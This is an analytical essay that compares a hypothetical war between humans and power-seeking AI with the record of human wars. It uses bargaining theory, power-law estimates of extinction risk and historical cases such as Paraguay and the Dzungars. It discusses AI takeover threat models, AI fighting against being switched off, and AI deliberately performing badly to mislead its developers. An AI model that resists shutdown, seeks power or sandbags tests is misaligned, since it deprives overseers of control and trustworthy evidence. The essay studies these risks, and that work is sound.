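# War with Advanced AI Compared with Wars between Humans

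## What is being compared

A war between humans and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical conflict in which AI systems with aims of their own fight people for power or resources. Because no such war has happened, writers who want to judge how likely or how bad one would be compare it with wars between humans. Historians have recorded those wars in detail, and political scientists have long argued over why they begin and end. Much of this knowledge applies to a war with AI if the two kinds of war are similar, but relying on it could lead people to underestimate or overestimate the danger if they are not.

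The comparison is already common. In 2023 a group of prominent figures signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is not obvious whether a disaster caused by AI would be more like a pandemic, which has no aims, or a war, in which at least two sides have their own aims.

### War and its neighbours

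*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) uses "war" broadly, for any large-scale, sustained and violent conflict that the parties fight to achieve some goal. Scholars who count wars need a stricter definition. The Correlates of War Project, which aims to catalogue every war since 1816, first defined war as sustained combat between organised armed forces with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths (Sarkees, *The COW Typology of War*). The project later specified that the deaths must fall within twelve months. Its founders, David Singer and Mel Small, set no minimum length for "sustained" combat. They used the word chiefly to exclude one-sided killing, such as the massacre of prisoners, and for civil wars they also required effective resistance by both sides. They measured a war's severity by deaths among military personnel alone.

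These rules give odd results when one side consists of software. A sudden attack that killed most of humanity before anyone could fight back would count as a massacre, not a war. A long struggle in which the AI side lost only data centres and robots might still count as a war, because human soldiers died in it. So the worst events that people fear from AI may not be the kind that records of past wars cover, which makes the modest death toll of most of those wars weak evidence about them.

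The phrase "AI war" also covers three different things. Much military writing concerns humans who fight other humans with AI weapons. *The Demise of Natural-Born Killers through Human-Machine Teamings Yet to Come* (Zweibelson, 2023) describes how the human operator's role is shifting. With a human "in the loop", the machine does nothing significant until a person approves it. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, a defence system might fire at incoming rockets at once but refer an approaching aircraft to its operator. At a further stage, operators fall "off the loop" because they are too slow. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the tempo of war might outrun human control some decades from now, a tipping point that some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity". Even then,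 human governments would have entered the war for their own ends.

AI systems are a belligerent, the "AI side", when they fight for aims of their own rather than as weapons that humans direct. Zweibelson makes the same distinction. He argues that humans have directed every war for at least 40 centuries, with technology remaining a tool, and that the great change would come when the tools acquired designs and motives unrelated to those of their makers. He adds that this could happen gradually, even invisibly, in which case nobody could say exactly when a weapon became an enemy.

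The AI side would not need a state. In Goldstein's analysis, it could be one very powerful agent, a swarm of weaker, identical agents, or a union, company or government of differing AI systems. They need only enough collective decision-making to compete with human states. He suggests that AI workers might first strike at the companies that employ them, then pool funds and protect one another, and eventually levy taxes backed by force. Without an AI state, the result could be a civil war, perhaps a guerrilla war, and he points out that civil wars account for most wars and casualties today. He thinks such a war would most likely start because existing states hold AI systems in something like slavery, which gives those systems a reason to revolt.

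An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. It need not involve fighting. AI systems might take power without it through persuasion, by legally amassing wealth, or by taking over one decision after another until people could no longer take them back. Military history offers little evidence about how often this would happen. A war can also stop well short of a takeover, for instance if the AI side fights only for protection against being switched off. An argument that war is unlikely therefore does not show that takeover is unlikely.

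### How large a gap in power the comparison can bear

Goldstein confines his analysis to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with broadly human abilities. In his usage, an AGI also has roughly a human level of power, can foresee others' choices and plan around them, and has goals that can conflict with human goals. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation.

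He stays in this middle range for two reasons. AI systems much weaker than humans might have hostile goals but could do little about them. With systems vastly stronger than humans, he argues, strategic models of conflict are no longer interesting, since nobody uses such models to explain why people step on ant-hills. The core of political science's bargaining model of war is that two enemies who expect a war to harm them both can both gain by settling. A person who steps on an ant-hill loses nothing by it, so a settlement would save that person nothing. The ants cannot offer or threaten anything, so there is no deal to strike and no deterrence to maintain.

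One participant in an online discussion of Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* thought this worry about power was overdone, arguing that the standard models of war still hold when the parties differ in power as well as values. In those models, the parties hold back from war because it would leave them worse off than trade would.

The two positions are closer than they look. The comparison can still hold when power is unequal, because a great power certain to crush a small one may still prefer a deal if conquest would bring heavy losses. But the smaller those losses, the worse the terms for the weaker side. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a stronger side sure of victory should accept any deal that leaves the weaker side less than a fifth. If the war would destroy only a thousandth, the weaker side can hold out for less than a thousandth, and if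 it would destroy nothing, the weaker side can hold out for nothing. The models still apply as the losses shrink, but the peace they predict for the weaker side goes from tolerable to hard to tell apart from defeat.

Very powerful people and states mostly trade with weak ones and leave them alive, which the economist Garett Jones has implied is evidence against doom from superintelligence. *AGI and War*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that human beings are at present the most valuable thing to fight over, because most of the value of production goes to human labour and skill rather than to natural resources or machines. Killing the people would therefore destroy most of what the winner could gain. An AI side that could do the work itself would not have this reason to spare them.

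Others doubt that there would be anyone to bargain with. A reader commenting on the online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* compares an AI catastrophe to a hurricane or an incoming asteroid, and remarks that negotiation with humans is a small part of an ant's survival problem. These comparisons fairly describe helplessness, but they leave out the adversary. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. AI systems that sought power would be trying, with some skill, to defeat whoever was containing them, even if they had no need to bargain.

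Much therefore depends on how easily AI systems could take power, and writers often leave their assumption about this unstated. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, classic analyses of the risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. If that assumption is false, an AI system considering a bid for power faces a much harder choice, with more to lose, and the history of human war is most useful for understanding that situation.

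### Likelihood, deaths and recovery

People who ask how dangerous a war with AI would be may be asking how likely it is, how many people it would kill, or whether the losers could ever recover. The danger can be high by one of these measures and low by another. Two sides might fight often but kill few people. A takeover without violence might kill nobody and yet be permanent. A country can lose a ruinous war and be rich again within a generation, as Germany and Japan were after 1945.

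The term "total war" refers to the aims of a war, though it sounds like it refers to deaths. In a total war, each side tries to disable the other completely, which it can do while leaving most of the enemy's people alive. In a limited war, both sides hold back some means or some targets, often because each is fighting for a better position in a later settlement. An extinction attack goes further than total war requires, because it is an attempt to kill all humans, or so many that the survivors could never regain their power.

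Carlsmith's report sets out six stages leading to the worst outcome from AI, each conditional on those before it. The first three are whether people will be able to build capable AI systems that plan and understand power, whether they will have strong incentives to do so, and whether systems that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use. The fourth is large-scale harm, which he illustrates with damage of more than a trillion dollars. The fifth is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity, and the sixth is the judgment that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He put the chance of all six by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later at more than 10 per cent. Neither number is an estimate of the chance of war, which none of the stages requires,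 or of the number of deaths. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also treats permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims.

Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, but he doesn't clearly define "disempower". He gives extinction as one example. When a critic asked for a clearer definition, he conceded that he could have given one and said he mainly had perpetual oppression or extinction in mind. Without that clarification, a reader could take the word to include a negotiated loss of status that left most people alive and comfortable, which would be a much milder claim.

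A motive for conflict does not determine how severe the conflict will be either. Many human conquerors badly wanted power but stopped far short of extermination. Many writers argue that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all have some reason to seek it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the argument must also show that these systems care so little about the consequences that they would accept the complete and catastrophic disempowerment of humanity to gain it.

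### What an analogy has to show

An analogy supports a conclusion only when the two cases share the features that caused the outcome in the known case. Carlsmith discusses a popular analogy in which humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. If AI systems become more intelligent than humans, the argument goes, they may come to control the fate of humans.

He finds the argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Intelligence may be only part of the cause, or not the cause at all, since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also did nothing deliberate to steer human evolution, whereas humans can control many aspects of how they build AI, and this difference could change the result. These objections don't prove the conclusion false, but anyone who draws the analogy still has to answer them.

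Most human wars left many survivors on both sides. Whether that is reassuring about a war with advanced AI depends on why those people survived. If they survived because nobody had weapons that could kill everyone, better weapons would remove that protection. If armies held back because their most destructive weapons endangered their own people, an AI side would have the same reason to hold back only if those weapons endangered it too. If the victors wanted subjects, labour or trading partners, human survival would depend on what an AI side wanted from humans, and for how long.

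### Four views

Some writers use the record of human wars to bound the danger of a war with AI. Human wars have been many and terrible, but none has come close to killing everyone. These writers expect a war with AI to fall within the same range unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

Goldstein accepts the comparison and draws a more pessimistic conclusion from it. Most conflicts between humans end without war because the parties can judge each other's strength, trust each other's promises and recognise common limits. He argues that humans and AI systems would find all three unusually difficult.

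Others expect the AI side to be so much stronger that the war would be a one-sided conquest rather than a fight between two armies. They see better precedents in the small expeditions that brought down empires.

Some writers also doubt that a capable AI would have much reason to fight, or to destroy what it could buy, govern or ignore. War is wasteful and risky even for the stronger side, and lawful ways to gain wealth may take fewer resources.

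These four views concern different questions. The appeal to the record is mainly about how many people would die, and Goldstein's argument is mainly about how likely a war is and whether the two sides could keep it limited. The prospect of conquest matters most to whether humans could recover. Someone could consistently believe both that a war with AI is improbable, because a capable AI would seldom choose one, and that humans would not recover if one happened.

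## The view that the record of human wars bounds the danger

People who reason from the record of human wars say that anyone who expects a future war to kill everyone must provide strong evidence, because such a war would kill many times more people than any war so far.

Forecasters call this the outside view. They start from how often similar things happened before, then adjust for what is special about the new case. Vasco Grilo's *Can a war cause human extinction?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out this view in detail. Grilo suspects that people who don't understand how an event would come about tend to guess a probability between 1 and 99 per cent, because they are used to such probabilities from everyday life. The true probability could be a billion times smaller. He also points out that populations replace their losses. The world's population grew by about 2 per cent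 during the First World War and almost 5 per cent during the Second.

The past six centuries also support the argument. Weapons improved enormously, but the share of humanity that died in conflict in a typical year did not clearly rise. Better weapons came with better defences, stronger states and more reasons not to use those weapons, so a forecast based on weapons alone will probably be too pessimistic.

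### How bad the worst wars were

The Second World War killed about 66 million people, or 3 per cent of everyone alive, according to *Great power war*, Stephen Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours. Other counts exceed 70 million. Only about 17 million of the dead were combatants, but most statistical studies of war leave out civilian deaths. The First World War killed about 9 million combatants, or half a per cent of humanity.

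Earlier wars may have been worse. Clare's profile puts the toll of Genghis Khan's conquests at about 9.5 per cent of the world's population, spread over two decades. The share could be anything from 5 to 15 per cent, since commonly quoted death tolls run from 20 million to 60 million and the world held perhaps 400 million people. The toll of the An Lushan rebellion in China (755–763) is even harder to measure. Imperial registers listed about 53 million people before it and about 17 million afterwards. If all the missing people had died, the rebellion would have killed around a sixth of humanity, but historians attribute most of the fall to undercounting, because officials could no longer count people who had fled or who lived in provinces that had stopped obeying the court.

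Even the ranking of the worst years depends on guesswork. In a second essay, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo used a catalogue of conflicts from 1400 to 2000 that includes civilian deaths. Its compiler, Peter Brecke, estimated that it captures only 3 to 5 per cent of the real deaths around 1400, but warned that this was little better than a wild guess. Grilo scaled up the early figures to match, which moved the deadliest years from the two world wars to the Thirty Years' War (1618–48), with a peak of almost 1 per cent of humanity killed in a single year.

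By most of these estimates, the worst war killed around a tenth of humanity or less. A war that caused human extinction would kill about 30 times as large a share of the population as the Second World War did, and more than 100 times as many people.

### What a power law implies about larger wars

Some wars are thousands of times as deadly as the typical one. In the Correlates of War data, the 95 wars between states since 1823 killed a median of about 8,000 combatants and an average of 334,000. The Second World War accounts for more than half of the total.

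Under a power law, multiplying the size of a war by a given factor divides its frequency by a fixed factor, whether the war is small or large. The probability density of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^(−α), and the chance of a war with at least *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^(−(α−1)). The smaller the exponent α, the more slowly frequency falls as wars get larger.

The scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the mid-twentieth century that the deadliness of wars follows a power law. Clauset (2019) tested this in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* and found that the 51 deadliest interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 fit a power law with an exponent of 1.53. On that curve, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare.

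Single attacks within a war follow a steeper curve than whole wars do. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives exponents of 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars but about 2.5 for the events within them, so an attack ten times as deadly is roughly 32 times as rare. The largest human wars were long sequences of such events, which people could have stopped at many points. A sudden extinction attack would not have to pass through those stages, so the statistics of whole wars are a poor guide to it.

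How wars grow also depends on who is fighting. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared each year's battle deaths with the previous year's for conflicts between 1946 and 2008. A tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as a fall of the same size. However, very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, while wars between states remained at risk of continual escalation. That would be mildly reassuring if a war with AI took the form of a civil war, as Goldstein thinks it might. But the data don't show why large civil wars de-escalate, and the cause might have no effect on AI systems.

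### From past wars to a chance of extinction

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller used a power law to estimate the chance of wars larger than any on record. *How bad could a war get?* (Clare and Martin, 2022) reports his estimates that any given war has about a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as bad as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing at least 8 billion battle deaths, which would mean human extinction.

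Wars have broken out about once every two years. At that rate, there would be about 38 in the 77 years to the end of the century. If each has a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction, the chance that at least one does is about 1.2 per cent. The same method gives an 18 per cent chance of a war twice as bad as the Second World War.

In *How likely is World War III?*, Clare (2022) arrived at a figure just under 1 per cent by making two changes that nearly cancel out. He doubled the risk per war to 6 in 10,000, because wars also kill civilians, so a war could kill everyone with fewer than 8 billion battle deaths. He then allowed for the possibility that war has become rarer since 1945. The chance of no war between great powers in the 77 years after 1945 was 21 per cent if the earlier risk of about 2 per cent a year still held, and about 73 per cent if that risk had fallen by four-fifths.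 Clare was initially 65 per cent confident that the risk had not changed, and he lowered this to 35 per cent because of the long peace.

In Clare's model, the chance of an extinction war over 77 years is about 2.3 per cent if the risk does not change. For a more peaceful case, he cut the number of wars by four-fifths and halved the chance that any one of them reaches extinction, which gives about 0.23 per cent. Weighting the two results at 35 and 65 per cent respectively gives 0.95 per cent. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety who discussed Clare's post preferred 0.1 per cent, because they doubted that the model holds for wars large enough to cause extinction.

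Uncertainty about the exponent alone makes the estimate imprecise. Of the 95 wars, 51 passed the threshold of 7,061 deaths at which Clauset's curve begins. Extending the curve from there to 8 billion deaths gives a risk of about 3.3 in 10,000 per war, very close to Braumoeller's estimate. But Clauset states a margin of error of 0.07 in either direction for the exponent, and varying the exponent within that margin gives risks from roughly 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000.

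Clare and Martin admit that of the seven works they found that fit a power law to war deaths, only two checked whether other curves would fit as well. Both found that they would. Two curves can fit the recorded wars equally well and still give very different probabilities for a war a hundred times as large.

### Whether the curve bends

A pure power law must fail above some death toll, because it puts no limit on deaths and the population is finite. Grilo points out that under a power law, a war that has killed 800 million people is exactly as likely to reach 8 billion deaths as a war that has killed 8 billion is to reach 80 billion, which is more people than exist. He concludes that the curve should bend downwards as death tolls approach the whole population, which makes the probability of extinction much lower than Clare's figure.

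To estimate how much less likely, he took the share of humanity that died in war in each year from 1816 to 2014 and kept the worst tenth of those years. He assumed that combatants made up half of the dead. He then fitted 111 types of curve to the data and calculated the chance of a year in which war kills everyone. One of the curves was the generalised Pareto distribution, which generalises the power law (also called the Pareto distribution). Under this distribution, the chance of exceeding a threshold by more than *y* is (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the far end of the curve is close to a power law. If ξ is negative, the curve reaches zero at a finite size, so anything larger is impossible.

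Grilo's best fit had a negative ξ and reached zero at a death toll below extinction, so the estimated risk was exactly zero. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data gave 0.0122 per cent a year, almost identical to the annual equivalent of Clare's estimate. His preferred figure was the median of the 100 best-fitting curves, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or one extinction war in about 16 trillion years.

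The table puts the estimates on the same footing, with annual risks converted to 77 years.

| Estimate of the risk of an extinction war | Per year | Over 77 years |
|---|---|---|
| Braumoeller's power law, one war every two years | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 87 |
| Clare, allowing for civilians and a more peaceful world | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 105 |
| Grilo, power law, data for 1816–2014 | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 107 |
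| Grilo, generalised Pareto, data for 1816–2014 | 0 | 0 |
| Grilo, median of 100 curves, data for 1816–2014 | 1 in 16 trillion | 1 in 200 billion |
| Mean of the same 100 curves | 1 in 760 | 1 in 10 |
| Grilo, power law, data for 1400–2000 | 0 | 0 |
| Grilo, generalised Pareto, data for 1400–2000 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 38 |
| Grilo, power law, 32 worst years of 1400–2000 | 1 in 110 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion |

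The median of the 100 curves makes extinction by war practically impossible, while the mean of the same curves gives it a one in ten chance by the end of the century. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Grilo's essay, argued for something like the mean, because if you don't know which curve is right, the few that give a high risk should dominate your estimate. Grilo replied that a handful of badly behaved curves should not outweigh dozens that give similar results. The results also differ between his two datasets. In the shorter one, the power law gives a noticeable risk and the generalised Pareto gives none, and in the longer one the reverse is true. He thinks the generalised Pareto fits the longer data badly, and he puts more trust in a power law fitted only to the 32 worst years.

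Grilo consulted Clauset, who was not persuaded by the bend. Clauset wrote that the largest wars are so few that chance alone can make a true power law appear to curve downwards, and that Grilo's measure of fit does not work well for this kind of data. Grilo reports his overall verdict as "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". Another problem is that Grilo fitted his curves to the logarithms of the death rates. Statisticians have good reason to expect a generalised Pareto distribution for the extreme values of many quantities, but Grilo acknowledges that the theory does not require logarithms to follow it.

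Clare conceded in the discussion that his own estimate was too high, but he thought Grilo had overcorrected. He objected that the years of a single world war are not independent events, and that about a third of the data come from before 1900, when a war across several continents was hardly possible. He also distrusted starting from such a tiny number, because almost no evidence could then raise the risk to a worrying level. Grilo answered that he meant the figure as a prior, an estimate made before considering the particular evidence, and not as his final view.

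In one reply, Grilo pointed out that curves giving a risk as high as Clare's also imply that a war deadly enough to kill a tenth of humanity in one year would have at least a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone. Clare found this way of putting it compelling and conceded that his estimate might be about ten times too high. In his profile for 80,000 Hours, he says that Braumoeller's model implies a risk of 1.5 per cent over a century for 50 wars, which he considers too high, and gives a range of 0.025 to 1 per cent.

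Grilo is probably right that a pure power law overstates the risk, but his preferred estimate is far more precise than the data allow. The worst year in his main dataset killed about 0.3 per cent of humanity, including civilian deaths at the rate he assumes. Extinction would kill more than 300 times that share, and we cannot learn the shape of the curve between those two points from any war on record.

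### Why past wars may be the wrong comparison

In every war in these datasets, both sides were human. A critic of Grilo asked whether the same method could show that AI will never kill everyone, by counting past deaths from machines such as cars and factory equipment. That count would be tiny, and we could learn nothing from it about a machine with aims of its own. Greenblatt made a similar objection using asteroids. Someone who looked only at two centuries of asteroid deaths might conclude that an impact could never kill a billion people, though we have good evidence from other sources about what large asteroids do.

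Grilo replied that wars have come within a factor of a few hundred of extinction, whereas recorded asteroid deaths fall short by a factor of at least ten million, so estimating extinction risk from the war data requires much less extrapolation. He accepted the point about machines, however. He said the arrival of a new species is a better comparison for advanced AI, and agreed that an astronomically low estimate of the risk from AI would make no sense. He still held that past wars are a strong reason to think humans will not go extinct through an "AI war", but did not specify whether AI would be a weapon or a belligerent in that war.

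When humans fight humans, the winner is human, so humanity goes extinct only if the winning side dies too. The share of the world's population that died in past wars therefore measures how close people came to destroying both sides at once. In a war against an AI side, humanity could go extinct by losing. A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* put the chance that nuclear weapons alone would directly cause extinction by 2100 well below 0.1 per cent. He treated all-out war with every kind of weapon, including one with "rogue AGI as belligerent", as a separate question.

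If the danger lies in losing, the relevant history is what happened to the peoples who lost. The standard data are badly suited to studying this. The Correlates of War Project begins in 1816 with 23 states, because before 1920 it required a population above 500,000 and diplomatic missions with Britain and France. A rival dataset with looser rules counts 135 states. The societies excluded under the stricter rules were mostly small or outside Europe, and many faced much stronger enemies.

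### Peoples who were nearly destroyed

Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870. Clare and Martin write that the war may have killed more than half of Paraguay's people, while 80,000 Hours gives a figure of about a quarter, including around half of the men. Hunger and disease caused many of the deaths. The allies wanted territory and the removal of Paraguay's ruler, Francisco Solano López, and the war ended when Brazilian soldiers killed him. Paraguay survived as a state because Brazil and Argentina were rivals and neither wanted the other to absorb what was left of it.

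In the 1750s the Qianlong emperor of China conquered the Dzungars, a western Mongol people. When they revolted, he ordered his generals to kill the men who could fight. The nineteenth-century historian Wei Yuan estimated that smallpox killed four in ten of the Dzungars and the army killed three in ten, while two in ten escaped to Russia or to the Kazakhs. The army gave many of the surviving women and children to its soldiers and allies as servants. The emperor did not need the Dzungars as taxpayers or farmers, because he could fill the land with settlers from elsewhere.

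The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, numbered about 1,700 when some 900 Māori invaded in 1835. They had a long-standing law against killing and decided not to fight. The invaders killed perhaps 200 to 300 of them and enslaved the rest, forbidding them to marry one another. The invaders could have killed everyone within weeks, but slaves were useful to them. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left. Many of the others had died of disease and ill-treatment. A colonial magistrate ended their slavery in 1863.

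Most defeated peoples fared much better than these three. Still, the worst losses for a single people, as a share of its population, have been far greater than the worst for humanity as a whole. The Paraguayans had rival conquerors, some Dzungars could flee to a foreign country, and the Moriori had some value as labour. These circumstances, rather than any inability of the victors to kill, help explain why anyone survived.

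A war between humanity and an AI side could lack all of these protections. No country would be neutral if all of humanity were the enemy, and an AI side that could do its own work would have little use for slaves. Rivalry among AI systems might still protect people, as the rivalry between Brazil and Argentina protected Paraguay.

The same cases also support the people who reason from the record. The Qing state had a large army, an order to exterminate the Dzungars and years to carry it out, yet some Dzungars survived. People run, hide and scatter, and the last few are much harder to find. Clare wondered how even a vastly extended Second World War could have reached every farmer in Australia. The record is biased, though, because it omits any people wiped out before anyone wrote about them.

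### What the record can bound

The record is most informative about wars that resemble those in it. If an AI side had roughly human power, depended on human workers and wanted a negotiated settlement rather than extermination, the most likely outcome would be a war with a modest death toll, with a small chance of a very large one. The record also rules out the most alarming curves, such as some that Grilo fitted to the longer data. These imply a 5 per cent chance of extinction every year, a risk that humanity would almost certainly not have survived from 1400 to 2000. Survival over those 601 years is hard to reconcile with any annual risk above about half a per cent. That limit applies only to the weapons and enemies of those centuries. It is also weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to study the record if humanity had died out.

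The record of human wars cannot bound the chance that an AI side would want everyone dead, or that it could kill everyone if it did. No belligerent in the data could have survived the death of all humans, so even the most ruthless needed some people to live. A low estimate of the danger from war between humans, even if correct, therefore does not establish how dangerous a war with AI would be.

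## Why peace might be harder to keep with AI than between humans

The record of past wars leaves out the many disputes that never became wars. States constantly quarrel over borders, trade and influence, but they usually settle because fighting would harm both sides. Anyone who expects a war with AI has to explain why humans and an AI side would not settle too. Goldstein argues that the usual ways of reaching a settlement would work badly between them.

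### Why enemies usually settle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon uses an example to show how both sides gain from settling. Two people have 100 dollars to divide. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. Otherwise they can fight, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 30 dollars to each on average, so both do better under any split that gives each more than 30.

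More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would leave A and B worse off by fractions *a* and *b* of the prize. A prefers peace if its share is above *p* − *a*, and B prefers peace if A's share is below *p* + *b*. The shares between those two points are the bargaining range.

Goldstein treats the cost of war as a share *d* of the prize that the fighting destroys. A can then expect *p*(1 − *d*) from a war and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). A will accept any share from *p*(1 − *d*) upwards, and B will let A have anything up to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The distance between the two is exactly *d*. If the sides are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, A can receive anything from 0.4 to 0.6. (Goldstein's text gives the upper end as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), but that is the least B will accept for itself, not the most it will let A have.)

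The model assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that neither likes to gamble. Fearon compares a leader who likes gambling to a compulsive gambler, and thinks few leaders have been like that, with Hitler a possible exception. Nobody knows whether AI systems would be equally cautious. If an AI valued a share of the prize at the square of its size, the whole prize would be worth four times as much to it as half. In the evenly matched example, it would then accept no less than 0.57 of the prize, and the bargaining range would shrink from 0.2 to about 0.03.

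### Disagreement about who would win

A deal becomes impossible when both sides are too confident. If A puts its own chance of victory higher than B does, A demands more and B offers less. The bargaining range disappears when their estimates differ by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If *d* is 0.2, the limit is 0.25. In that case, an AI that thought it had a 70 per cent chance of winning would demand at least 0.56 of the prize, while humans who put that chance at 40 per cent would offer no more than 0.52.

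The more a war would destroy, the more the sides can disagree about their chances of winning and still have a deal they both prefer to fighting. If *d* is the share of the prize that war would destroy, a deal exists as long as their estimates of one side's chance of winning differ by no more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy half the prize, this limit is 1, so a deal exists however much they disagree. If it would destroy only a twentieth, a difference of about 5 percentage points is enough to rule one out.

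In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. With estimates that far apart, a deal would have been possible only if war had destroyed about a third of what was at stake. Fearon attributes much of the disagreement to information that only Japan had. It had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and few foreigners understood how good its reformed army was. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians would have dismissed claims of strength as boasting, and revealing the full war plan would have helped them defeat it.

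Fearon argues that fully rational opponents can disagree about the odds of winning only if they have different information. Even when the odds are hard to judge, two sides that know equally little should arrive at the same estimate, and an agreed estimate of 50 per cent leaves as much room for a deal as one of 90 per cent.

Most of Goldstein's evidence concerns how hard the odds would be to judge:

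- Researchers measure AI systems with tests, such as sets of multiple-choice questions, but nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war.
- Much of the fighting might be over information and control of the internet, and there is little experience of such conflicts.
- Humans and AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses, and some weapons that kill people would do nothing to software.
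- Human rivals have often fought each other before, whereas humans and AI systems never have.
- AI systems learn their strategies in training, and developers have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals.
- Systems can behave in surprising ways outside the conditions in which people tested them.
- They might make decisions within nanoseconds, with effects on a war that are hard to predict.

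Goldstein accepts that all this might leave both sides equally unsure, so he adds reasons to expect them to disagree. AI systems might analyse the same evidence differently than humans do. Many people doubt that AI could ever act as an independent agent, and leaders who share that doubt may treat victory as certain and see nobody to bargain with. Each side would also have an incentive to bluff, and bluffs work better when the truth is hard to check.

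Hidden strength is a harder problem than hidden motives, according to *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström's (2024) survey of the theory. If both sides know the balance of power, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to strength, and both will accept it even if neither knows how much the other dreads fighting. If one side's strength is secret, it has to persuade the other that it deserves a large share, but it would make the same claims if it were weak. Weak sides stop bluffing only if large demands carry some risk of war. So when strength is secret, no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace, even if the sides can sign a binding treaty.

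An AI side's strength might depend heavily on secrets. If it had found flaws in the software that runs an electricity grid, it couldn't prove this without helping people repair them. But developers can run copies of an AI system many times and study what it does, which no state can do with a rival's army. The system could mislead them by deliberately performing badly, but the developers would still start with far more evidence than the Russians had about Japan.

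Goldstein recommends better tests of military ability, more research into how AI systems work inside, and war games that include AI. These would make war less likely even if they showed that the AI side was strong, as long as both sides believed the results.

Fearon doubts that secret strength has been a major cause of disagreement in human crises. If it had been, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes have concluded that it was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this. He suggests that leaders' limited ability to reason through a complicated question may matter more. That makes Goldstein's point about human overconfidence more persuasive than his point about bluffing, since a war with AI would be unusually complicated to predict.

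### A side that keeps growing stronger

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning a war today may still fight if they expect those odds to change. Suppose humans and an AI side bargain over a prize worth 1 in each of two rounds. A war in the first round settles both rounds and destroys 20 per cent of each prize. Humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war in the first round, but only a 10 per cent chance in the second because the AI side is improving.

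| Human choice in the first round | First prize | Second prize | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 1.44 |
| Wait, with the AI side conceding the whole first prize | 1 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 1.08 |

In the second round, humans could expect only 0.08 from a war, so an AI side that set the terms would not need to offer them more than that. Even if humans won the best terms the AI side would accept, they would get 0.28 in that round and 1.28 in total, which is still worse for them than fighting now.

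Both sides would prefer a lasting deal to an early war. If humans received 0.8 in each of the two rounds, they would have 1.6 in total, and the AI side would have 0.4 instead of the 0.16 it could expect from an early war. But by the second round humans could no longer force the AI side to hand over 0.8, so it would have no reason to, and humans can foresee this in the first round. This is a commitment problem, and if humans attack because of it, they are fighting a preventive war.

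The result depends on the odds of victory and on how much war would destroy. If the AI side sets the terms in the second round, humans do better to wait as long as their chance of victory then is above 55 per cent. With the original odds, waiting is also better if war would destroy more than about 41 per cent of each prize.

In Fearon's own model, the rounds continue forever. The rising side's chance of victory is *p*₁ now and *p*₂ from the next round onwards. War inflicts a loss of *c* on the declining side, and both sides value each round at a fraction δ of the one before. The declining side attacks if δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ exceeds *c*(1 − δ)². If δ is 0.9 and the loss from war equals one round's entire prize, a rise in the other side's chance from 10 to 13 per cent is enough to make the declining side attack. Such a small rise is enough because the loss of power lasts forever, while the loss from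 war occurs only once.

States have lived through much larger shifts in power without fighting, so the model leaves out something that restrains them. Fearon doesn't think the preventive motive alone caused the First World War. German leaders feared Russia's growing power, but at the start of the July crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. He thinks the preventive motive made them much more willing to risk war, and that it probably combines with other causes in other cases too.

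In this model, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not because it expects a later attack. People could therefore start a preventive war against AI without believing that AI would ever try to kill them. They would only need to expect that it could one day dictate terms to them.

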